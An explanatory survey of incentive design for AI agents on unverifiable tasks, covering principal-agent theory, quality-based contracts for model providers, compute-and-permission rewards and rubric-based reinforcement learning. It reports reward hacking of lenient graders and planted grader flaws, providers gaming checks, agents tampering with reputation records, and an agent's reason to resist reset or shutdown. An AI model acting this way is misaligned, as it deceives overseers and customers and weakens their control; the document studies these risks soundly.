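# Incentive design for AI agents whose work cannot be formally specified or verified

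## Why some work cannot be specified or checked, and what an incentive is for an AI

Incentive design is the part of economics that studies how one party can get good work from another when the two differ in what they want or know. Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Shareholders and chief executives are one such pair, and patients and surgeons are another. The newest agents are AI systems, specifically language models that can use a browser, files and other software to plan and carry out long jobs with little supervision. A firm runs each of these systems, and for many purposes that firm is also the agent.

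Some of the work AI agents do is easy to check. A program passes or fails its tests, and proof-checking software accepts or rejects a proof. Marketing plans and medical advice have no such test. Tasks like these are unverifiable, meaning that no practical procedure can reliably distinguish good work from bad when the reward is due.

Suppose a consultancy asks an AI agent to summarise the research on four-day working weeks for a manufacturer that will decide next month whether to adopt one. The consultancy can specify the length, deadline and citation format, but it cannot write down everything it wants. For example, it may not specify how much weight a small careful trial deserves against a large sloppy survey, or whether the agent should speak up if the client has asked the wrong question. The law article *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives a larger example, in which a user tells an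 agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform without specifying the platform, the customers or the kind of marketing.

The consultancy also cannot see how hard the agent worked. The agent may have read in full all forty papers that the summary cites, or only their abstracts.

The finished summary doesn't show whether the agent missed an important study. To find out, somebody would have to search the literature again, which is the job the consultancy wanted to hand over. The client will see the results of shorter weeks in a year or two, long after the invoice, and they will be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened at the factory. Kolt compares this to relying on an investment adviser, where the information or standards needed to judge a decision may not exist on the day it is made.

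### Hidden action

Economists call the unseen effort hidden action, or moral hazard. When it occurs without the other two gaps, it has a neat solution. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a goldmine owner who cannot see whether her miner works hard. Hard work gives a 2/3 chance of finding $2,000 of gold and a 1/3 chance of finding $500. Slacking reverses the odds. Under a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from effort, so he slacks. The owner foresees this and pays as little as she can, which is zero in this example because the miner has no other job to go to. Her expected profit is 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000.

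Now let her pay a bonus w only when the large find turns up. If effort costs the miner c, he works hard when

(2/3)w − c ≥ (1/3)w, that is, when w ≥ 3c.

With a bonus of $100, the figure Rauba and colleagues use, the owner expects 2/3 × $1,900 + 1/3 × $500, or about $1,433. The bonus leaves her better off, even though she never watches him work.

A bonus for finding gold works because anyone can weigh gold, but a bonus for a good research summary needs somebody who can recognise one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a more radical textbook solution, which is to sell the whole project to the agent. The miner pays a lump sum, keeps all the gold and needs no supervision, provided he has the money and does not mind the risk. The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward that included everything the principal cares about, and the principal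 would again face the problem of writing it all down.

Rauba and colleagues give some reasons to think that hidden action may matter as much with software as with people, even though software can log every page it opens. A model that supervises another does not automatically have what the other has read, since each works from its own limited context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once). A model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, are very hard to interpret. And an agent typically composes its explanation after the fact. A log can show that the agent opened a paper, but not whether the paper influenced the summary.

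AI agents also differ from people in why they might shirk. Most people dislike work, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a developer can in principle give an AI agent a reward that leaves it no reason to shirk. They think the problem remains, because nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. The agent that skims forty abstracts may have learned to do so because skimming scored as well as reading during its training.

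### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

A complete contingent contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that people can rarely write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, saw the same structure in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. This function corresponds to the contract and has gaps for much the same reasons. The left and middle columns below follow their comparison, and the right column applies it to the consultancy.

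| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps | In the research summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | The designer overlooks a side effect | The brief does not mention retracted papers |
| Drafting costs time and thought | Engineering costs time and thought | A full list of caveats would take longer than the summary |
| A court could not observe or verify the term | No known technique can teach the reward | "Be fair to both sides" |
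| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | The client changes the brief after a first draft |
| The parties leave the gap to a court | The designer leaves the gap to a third party | A senior colleague rules on what "recent" meant |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add strategic behaviour to the list, but more hesitantly, since a designer does not bargain with a machine over its reward. Their example of a gap is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system kept circling the same targets and never finished the race. This is a case of reward hacking, because the system raised its score without doing the work better. Some such errors come from carelessness, but they claim that most of the interesting ones do not, and that designers should expect gaps and plan around them.

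When a job has several parts and only some of them are measurable, strong rewards for the measurable parts pull effort away from the rest. The contract theorists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made this point in 1991 with the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid by test scores will teach to the test, so a flat salary may produce better schooling. The better contract therefore sometimes leaves out rewards for things that are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI, arguing that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward.

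Incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do because courts, customs and gossip supply the missing terms, and both sides know this when they make the deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room and is rewarded only for that. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms walks round it, because she knows she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job, get a bad name with other employers or feel ashamed. A fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" is a poor substitute, because if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, the robot may need to knock the vase over.

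Language models have changed part of this situation since 2018. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) observe in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that these models absorb a great deal about norms from their training text, but that rules tied to a particular context have had less attention. A current model can probably identify that vases matter. The worker in the example knows this too, but she also faces a penalty if she ignores it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought such outside penalties would be hard to transfer to machines.

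### Three ways to reach an AI with an incentive

Whether they transfer depends on where the incentive acts. It can change the model during training, appear in the prompt as information about consequences, or apply to whoever deploys the model.

Training is the most direct. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For mathematics, or for code with a test suite, a program can do the scoring. For a research summary the score has to come from somebody's opinion. One common method collects human choices between pairs of answers and fits a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Stanczak and colleagues set out the usual formula, in which r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x:

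P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Fitting adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score new answers that no person has read.

Developers can also have a language model mark the answer, for instance against a set of written principles. A language model used this way is a grader, which papers also call a judge or a verifier. Reward models and graders both produce a proxy reward, the measured score that training or payment depends on, as distinct from what the principal wants. For example, Stanczak and colleagues note that a model may learn to write long answers because they are scored as helpful, whether or not they help anyone.

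"Incentive" can be defined without any view about what a model feels or wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives that are present from those a learner pursues, since a learner may lack the capacity, training or luck to discover which behaviours are rewarded. For example, a grader might give extra marks for admitting that the evidence is thin, but a model that never happened to admit this in training would never receive them. In practical terms, then, an AI has an incentive towards a behaviour when its training makes that behaviour more likely.

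The prompt works differently. A principal can tell a finished model that good work will earn a tip, or that bad work will cost it the job, and the weights stay exactly as they were. The message can have an effect only if the model already behaves as though the outcome mattered. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, states the condition for deterrence. With p as the chance of detection, misconduct does not pay when

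U(default) > (1 − p) × U(misconduct) + p × U(caught),

where U is the value that the system's conduct implies it places on each outcome. Put the default at 0, successful misconduct at 1 and capture at −4, and any p above one in five is enough. The framework assumes a system that acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and it treats this as a description of behaviour with no implication about consciousness.

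The evidence is mixed on whether current models fit that description. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as textbook economic agents would, and other work that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used difficult academic benchmarks to test the popular belief that tipping or threatening chatbots improves their answers. They found no meaningful overall effect, although performance on single questions changed a lot in unpredictable directions. This is good evidence that offering tips doesn't make a model more capable. It is weaker evidence about the consultancy's case, where the agent can read the papers and the question is whether it will. A promised tip cannot supply an answer that the model does not know, but a credible warning of an inspection might still change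 which of two available methods it uses.

Finally, financial incentives can work through the deployer. If the consultancy drops a supplier whose agent writes poor summaries, the supplier can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or buy a better one, even if the model gets no information about the loss. If the supplier changes nothing, it will lose customers and its agent will do a smaller share of all summarising. This second mechanism is selection, and it needs no response from the supplier. Both mechanisms work only if someone can trace an agent to its owner. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls on governments to build legal infrastructure that includes registration and identification of autonomous agents.

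### Kolt's objection

Kolt doubts that many of the traditional incentives suit AI agents. Profit sharing and fines work on people by appealing to their self-interest. AI agents arguably have none, and Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Making them care about it could backfire, because an agent with its own finances to protect has a conflict of interest with everyone it works for, and agency law exists to contain such conflicts.

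The other half of the objection concerns competence. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motives, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy when a customer brings an unfamiliar problem may simply be unable to do the job, and a larger reward would not change that.

Against the prompt channel this seems to me... 

a serious objection, because a promised tip presupposes a system to which tips matter. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, disagree even here. In their view an agent need not value money for its own sake. It only has to be pursuing some goal that a fine, a seizure of assets or a loss of computing power would obstruct, and it has to learn of the risk while it works. They offer an interactive simulation in support and invite sceptics to try it. The argument is plausible for agents that hold resources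 and run for a long time, and much less so for one that writes a single summary and stops.

The objection about self-interest does not rule out incentives that work through training. Lemley and Casey go on to say that robots will maximise whatever their programming tells them to maximise, and training can change what that is. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that, unlike in ordinary economics, a developer can modify an AI's utility function in response to what the AI has done. An employer cannot do that to an employee. The agenda adds that a system that can tell it is in training may act to avoid the change.

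Training can partly overcome a model's lack of competence, because the scores used to steer its behaviour can also improve its skills. But the scores help only as far as the grader can recognise competent work, and recognising it is the original difficulty with unverifiable tasks.

Incentives can also influence the firms that deploy AI agents. Firms want money and customers, and in a footnote to the 2025 draft of *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt cites the argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. Penalizing a firm can even address an agent's incompetence, because the firm can withdraw an agent that can't do the work. Arbel and colleagues warn against relying on incentives for firms alone. Owners may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what their agents will do, and monitoring every step would use up the savings that made delegation attractive.

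### Pay, peers and reputation

There are three kinds of remedy. The first, pay and penalties, ties money or a training reward to a score or to the findings of an audit, which is a costly inspection of some of the work. This works only if the measurement gives at least some information about quality, as the gold did.

In peer monitoring, other agents judge the work. They can compare answers, report misconduct or punish it themselves, and they can keep up with the speed and volume of the work, which human supervisors cannot. Kolt calls the approach promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch and detecting misconduct does not by itself penalise it.

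Reputation helps when work can only be judged later. A summary that nobody can judge on delivery may look foolish a year later, and a record of past conduct lets that late judgment affect who gets the next commission. This also gives agents a reason to tamper with the record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should blacklist an agent permanently, and what happens if agents can erase or falsify their histories. They cite a theoretical result by Harry Pei that cooperation always breaks down when long-lived players can manipulate their own records.

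## Paying a model provider by a noisy quality score

Suppose the consultancy buys its summaries from a model provider that charges by the token (a word fragment). The consultancy has asked for the provider's best model, but it sees only the text that comes back. A model's output varies from run to run, so any weak summary could be bad luck, and the provider can save money at little risk by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. This is the goldmine problem again, with the choice of model in place of the miner's effort.

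*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) replaces the price per token with a payment that depends on quality. The customer announces a payment for each possible quality score. The provider then picks a model and returns the text. A grader or a set of tests scores the text, and the customer pays the amount announced for that score.

Say that the cheap model's summaries pass the grader 50% of the time and the strong model's 80%, and that the strong model costs 3 cents more per summary. The customer pays a bonus B for a pass and nothing for a fail. Taking the cheap model's cost as zero, the provider does at least as well with the strong model when

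0.8B − 3 ≥ 0.5B, that is, when 0.3B ≥ 3.

So B must be at least 10 cents. The strong model earns it 80% of the time, which makes the expected payment 8 cents.

This grader rejects a fifth of the strong model's summaries and accepts half of the cheap model's, so its judgment of any single summary is unreliable. The contract still works because it only needs the strong model to pass more often than the cheap one. But the customer must already know that the strong model is worth paying for, because the contract only gives the provider a reason to use that model and doesn't establish whether its summaries are good.

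A noisier grader makes the contract more expensive. If the pass rates are 60% and 70%, the condition becomes 0.1B ≥ 3, so B rises to 30 cents and the expected payment to 21 cents, even though the strong model costs the same as before. If both models pass equally often, no bonus is large enough to make the provider use the strong one.

At that price the customer may do better with the cheap model. Paying 21 cents raises the pass rate by ten percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a pass is worth at least $2.10. A customer that ran both models itself would switch to the strong one once a pass was worth 30 cents.

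### Why the provider keeps a surplus

Only 3 of the 8 cents cover the strong model's cost, and the provider keeps the other 5. The customer has to leave the provider that much because it could make 5 cents by running the cheap model and collecting the bonus half the time. With the noisier grader, the provider keeps 18 of 21 cents.

Fines would remove the surplus. Suppose the customer pays 5 cents for a pass and collects 5 cents for a fail. The gap between passing and failing is still 10 cents, so the incentive is the same, but the strong model now brings in an average of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 cents, exactly its cost. Saig and colleagues rule out fines by assuming limited liability, meaning that payments never go below zero. They assume this because money normally flows only from the customer to the provider. Some registries of AI agents get around this restriction by using a deposit that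 the provider forfeits for bad work.

The customer can also shrink the surplus by judging several summaries together. If it pays a bonus only when both summaries in a pair pass, the provider earns the bonus 64% of the time with the strong model and 25% with the cheap one. A bonus of 15.4 cents is then enough to cover the extra 6 cents the strong model costs per pair, and the expected payment falls from 8 cents a summary to about 4.9.

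That saving depends on the customer staying for both summaries. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies customers that can leave at any time. A customer that leaves at the first failure never owes an all-or-nothing bonus, so a provider that expects this uses the cheaper model. Paying for each pass fails when the customer needs only one good answer and leaves once it has it, because it pays one bonus whichever model the provider used. On the coding benchmark the paper uses, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run, so a provider paid only for the first success would choose Sonnet.

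Their remedy bases payment on the whole record of passes and fails when the customer leaves. The provider receives a fixed sum if that record is at least as likely under the strong model as under the cheap one. With pass rates of 80% and 50%, two passes and a fail have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the strong model and 0.125 under the cheap one, so the provider just qualifies for payment. After one pass and one fail, it gets nothing. The sum has to be large enough for the worst exit rule the customer might follow, so the customer's freedom to leave raises the price.

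### When the customer does not know the costs

A real customer would not know the 3-cent figure. The 2024 contracts need only an upper bound, b, on how much more the strong model costs than any alternative. The customer sets the payments as if every alternative saved the provider the full b. A customer that believes the gap could be as much as 4 cents offers a bonus of 13.3 cents. It overpays if b is too high and may get the cheap model if b is too low.

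When the grader gives marks from 1 to 10, the customer must also decide which marks to reward. Saig and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a problem in statistics, namely to decide from the mark whether the strong model wrote the text. Let TP be the chance that the strong model's text earns the payment and FP the chance that a cheap model's text does, taking whichever cheap model is most often mistaken for the strong one. The expected payment is

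b / (1 − FP/TP),

and the best contract rewards the marks that make FP/TP as small as possible. For the first example the formula gives 3 / (1 − 0.5/0.8) = 8 cents, as before.

They then used published benchmark scores and estimates of electricity use to calculate contracts for Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, which come in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The customer wants the largest version. Not knowing the provider's costs raised the bonus the customer had to offer by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval, two sets of programming problems. MBPP has the easier problems but needed the larger bonus, because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower on it.

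The third test is closer to unverifiable work. It used the 80 conversational questions in MT-Bench, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. A customer who knew the costs would expect to pay $4.19 per million tokens, and one who knew only an upper bound on them would expect to pay $4.82, or 15% more. The electricity costs $0.64, so the second customer would pay over seven times the running cost. The payments have to be this high to make sure the provider uses the large model, because GPT-4's scores for the three models overlap so much.

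That contract pays only for top marks, which might put off a provider that dislikes risk. A customer who wants to limit the largest single payment should instead pay nothing for the lowest mark, a basic rate for the middle ones and extra for the highest. This lowers the maximum from $12.20 to $6.63 but raises the expected payment to $5.48. Not knowing the costs adds about 8% to the maximum under this contract (the paper gives 1.7%, which is inconsistent with its own figures).

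The cheapest contract, at $0.92, drops the rule that a higher mark must never earn less than a lower one. Its average and spread imply that it pays $73.40 on about one answer in 80 and nothing on the rest. With so few questions, that rare payment more likely reflects chance than quality.

No one has tested these contracts on real providers. The calculations assume that both sides know how each model scores and that the provider only chooses which model to run. A provider could instead tune the cheap model to get higher scores from the grader without doing better work, and models can become very good at this during training.

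The provider could also run the right model but use fewer tokens. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) lets the provider choose both the model and the number of tokens, and pays it a fixed share of the value of correct answers. More tokens improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. As the share rises, the provider uses more tokens on the smaller model, then switches to the larger one at a threshold. For two small Llama models on competition mathematics, the theory predicted a threshold of 37%, and a simple learning algorithm in the provider's role switched at 41%. For another pair, no share would have led the provider to switch, because the stronger model's extra accuracy was worth less than it cost. These experiments used questions with known answers and free checking, so they support the theory of how a provider would respond to a reliable score but don't test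 its response to an unreliable one.

### Buying a second evaluation

A better grader makes the strong model easier to recognise, so the customer can offer less. In the worked example, moving from the 60/70 grader to the 50/80 grader saves 13 cents in expected payments, so the better grader is worth buying if it costs less than that. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of starting with a cheap check and buying the expensive one only after certain results.

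Their main example uses 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general questions, and a provider that can run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The first check is free and very crude. It tests whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. In the second, which costs 30 cents, a person judges whether the answer is better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. They assume an answer that wins this comparison is worth $2 to the customer.

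Under the best contract, the customer inspects only short answers, paying 47 cents for each one that wins and 3 cents for any long answer. This makes GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice, and the customer gains $1.00 per answer after its costs, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspection costs little on average. Win rates also differ more between models on short answers. GPT-4o won with 55% of its short answers, GPT-4o mini with 44% and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 5%. On long answers, the figures were 46%, 39% and 22%.

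A provider could exploit the contract by telling the cheap model, GPT-4o mini, to be brief. The model's short answers earn about 21 cents on average, and its long ones earn 3. An honest provider averages under 6 cents, so the exploit could earn much more even if brevity halved the model's wins. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes the provider can choose a model but cannot change its instructions.

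A second evaluation is worth buying selectively when its cost is moderate compared with the value of a good answer. If inspection is nearly free, the customer should inspect everything, and if it is very expensive, nothing. In the AlpacaEval example, the advantage was greatest when a good answer was worth about $3, and some of it remained when inspection cost five times as much or one-fifth as much. The 14% figure is less certain. When Saig and colleagues redrew the prompts at random, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of the draws, by 1.5% to 21%.

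The price of testing also affects which results the customer should check further. In a coding example from the same 2026 paper, the customer runs two tests and may then run eight more. When tests are cheap, it should run the extra eight if the first two both pass. At higher prices, it should instead run them if the first two both fail, which is rare when the provider uses the strongest model. At still higher prices, it should not run them at all.

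In principle, the customer could avoid most of the grading cost by inspecting at random. The customer with the 10-cent bonus could grade one summary in a hundred and pay $10 if it passes, which would cut the grading bill by 99% without changing the provider's expected income. Grading one in ten thousand with a $1,000 bonus would be cheaper still. There is no best contract, because the customer can always save more by inspecting less often and raising the bonus, eventually to implausible amounts. Saig and colleagues consider two realistic limits, one where the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance and one where an inspection can never increase the provider's pay. Random inspection can still help under either limit, but it saves only about 4% in their numerical example.

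### Choosing how many agents to employ

So far the customer has been able to adjust only the payment to a single provider. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Korok Ray studies a principal who chooses both the number of AI agents on a job and their rewards. He proves that the conditions of the work affect the best team size but not the best incentives, so a principal with two different projects should give them teams of different sizes and pay every agent on the same terms. The result still holds when a supervisory AI manages the team. If supervisors and workers vary in quality, the best supervisors should be matched with the best workers.

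This seems to conflict with the worked example, where a change in the pass rates tripled the bonus. One difference is that Ray's principal can change the size of the team when conditions change, while a customer buying one summary cannot. His result is also purely theoretical and assumes that the agents respond to rewards and penalties. A little evidence supports that assumption. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought the models' behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts.

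### Paying an agent in compute and authority

A bonus in cents influences the firm that runs the model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Jipu Su, 2026) proposes rewarding the agent itself with resources it can use. The proposal is for personal assistants that keep the same memory and accounts for months. Each assistant has a basic allowance of computation, earns more for verified successes, and receives a further reserve only if it stays in service. It also gains permissions in stages. At the lowest level it can only read files, and it can then earn the right to draft documents, send messages and run code. At the highest level it can spend money or sign things, with the owner's approval each time. A verified incident lowers its level.

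Su sets three conditions for an incentive. First, the owner must control the resource and the agent must be able to see it. Second, the amount must depend on verified results. Third, the agent must be able to use what it gets. A line in a prompt promising a bonus fails the first two. The second is the hardest to meet when the task cannot be verified.

Future pay can make up for weak checking, because an agent that loses its position loses everything it would have earned later. Su expresses this as a minimum value for δ, the weight that the agent's behaviour gives to the next task relative to the present one:

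δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L,

where u_L is the agent's net gain from a task when it cuts corners and u_H its net gain when it works hard. If cutting corners yields 4 and hard work 3, δ must be at least one quarter. The true threshold is probably higher. The derivation treats cutting corners as certain to end the relationship and hard work as certain to preserve it, yet in Su's own model either can end in success or failure.

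Su also acknowledges that an agent has a reason to resist being reset or switched off if it gains from staying in service. The design therefore keeps new agents' permissions low and lets the owner reset an agent without its agreement.

The full scheme has run only in a simulation, with artificial agents that Su programmed to respond to incentives. Their return, measured as value produced per unit of cost, rose from 7.09 under a fixed set-up to 16.67, and the share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33% to 12%. Most of the gain came from matching models and permissions to tasks. Removing the system that assigned models and other resources to each task cut the return by 79%, and removing the ladder of permissions cut it by 48%. Removing the rewards for long service made no difference, and changing the size of the bonus had no clear effect. The agents worked harder under the full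 scheme, but Su had given them a preference for effort that the agents under the other schemes lacked.

Su also ran 240 trials with real language models, on 60 office-style tasks that a program could check. Telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success changed its success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference well within chance and consistent with the earlier finding that tips and threats do little. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and allowing one retry after a failure, raised success to 100% but multiplied the cost by 4.8, so the value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. The trials show that better resources produce better work, but none of the models could earn or lose anything by its conduct, so it is still untested whether a real model would work better for the prospect of a larger budget or a promotion.

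## Training a model on a written checklist of quality

A supplier can also use a grader's scores to retrain its model. A single mark out of ten doesn't show why one summary scored higher than another, so developers often divide quality into a written checklist, called a rubric. Each prompt has its own rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid and gives each item a weight. A grader checks the answer against each item, and the weighted share of items the answer satisfies becomes the reward.

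Rubrics suit work that has no answer key, but the score is still a proxy reward, so it is open to reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, and measured how much of the improvement was real. Their reward is

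R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ adds up the desirable criteria, which have positive weights, and Σ₋ the undesirable ones, which have negative weights. An answer therefore earns points for what it includes and for the faults it avoids.

Take a rubric for the summary on four-day weeks with three criteria:

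- "Reports the change in output and the number of firms studied" (5 points)
- "States that most of the evidence comes from office work" (3 points)
- "Recommends a policy the client did not ask about" (−2 points)

A summary reports the change in output but not the number of firms, leaves out the point about office work and makes no stray recommendation. It should score (0 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.2. A grader that passes the first criterion because the summary meets the first half of it gives a score of (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

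The grader's mistake changes what the model learns. The model writes several answers to each prompt, 16 in this study, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the other 15 summaries leave out both the output and the number of firms but are otherwise the same. An accurate grader would give all 16 a score of 0.2, and training would change nothing. The lenient grader scores the summary that includes one of the two half a point higher, so the model learns to write half-answers. Training doesn't then push it to add the missing half, because doing so would earn no more points.

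### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 scientific ones. They trained it twice in each field, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel took no part in training, so the model could not learn the panel's weaknesses.

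On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its mistakes mostly favoured the model. In science it wrongly passed 20% of criteria and wrongly failed 4%.

The contracts for model providers could work with a grader this unreliable because the provider could only choose between fixed models. Training instead makes many small changes to the model itself and keeps those the grader scores higher, whether or not they improve the work.

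To track this, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the grader had newly passed since the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of those new passes, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new passes the whole panel rejects / weight of all new passes.

If the new passes are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%. One panel vote in the model's favour is enough for a pass to stand, so the measured rate is probably too low.

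Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using a more capable student did not prevent the rise under the weak grader. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with that grader, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

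These rates cover only new passes, so they don't mean that most of the model's score was false. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 during training with the weak grader, then fell to 0.36. But the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, so it could already do most of what the rubric asked. Training the model without showing it the rubric recovered only a small part of that ability.

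The same reversal appeared on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but their scores give 19%). The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

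The panel also consists of language models, so it could share some of the graders' blind spots. On a separate set of answers, its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. Judged by agreement with human experts, the weak grader was only four to six points worse than the strong one on a 100-point scale. That gap looks minor in an ordinary accuracy test, but it became large once a model was trained against the graders.

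### How graders go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong passes from the four main runs and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples on the right illustrate these types using the research summary.

| The grader's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The summary gives the change in output but not the number of firms |
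| Treats an implied point as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The summary says that "results vary", and the grader infers a warning about small trials |
| Accepts a related point in place of the required one | 29.4% | The rubric asks about output per hour, and the summary discusses morale |

The grading instructions said explicitly that a criterion fails if any part of it is missing, so clearer instructions are unlikely to fix the most common error. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the proportions of each type of mistake were almost the same and barely changed during training.

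In ordinary training, nobody has a full list of the grader's flaws or knows when the model began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known flaws in the grader. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary grade whenever an answer contains a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed layout and praise for the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions in eight runs, each with one planted flaw.

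The model exploited the flaw in six of the eight runs. It started adding blessings to its health answers after 68 steps and praising itself in the instruction-following task after 478. It found a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced the two together. In the other two runs, the model never learned to collect the bonus, though it was available throughout.

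Exploiting the flaws also made the model worse at its job. Training with no planted flaw raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. So one flaw in the grader can leave a model worse than it was before training.

### What the checklist leaves out

Better graders would reduce all these errors, but the rubric itself may be incomplete. To separate the two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that had trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

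| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer about anaemia in pregnancy, but not every way the answer could mislead.

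After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria about content, up from 27.6%, but its score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which went from 26% to 60%, yet the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy criteria of this kind by adding a stock warning, without reasoning about safety.

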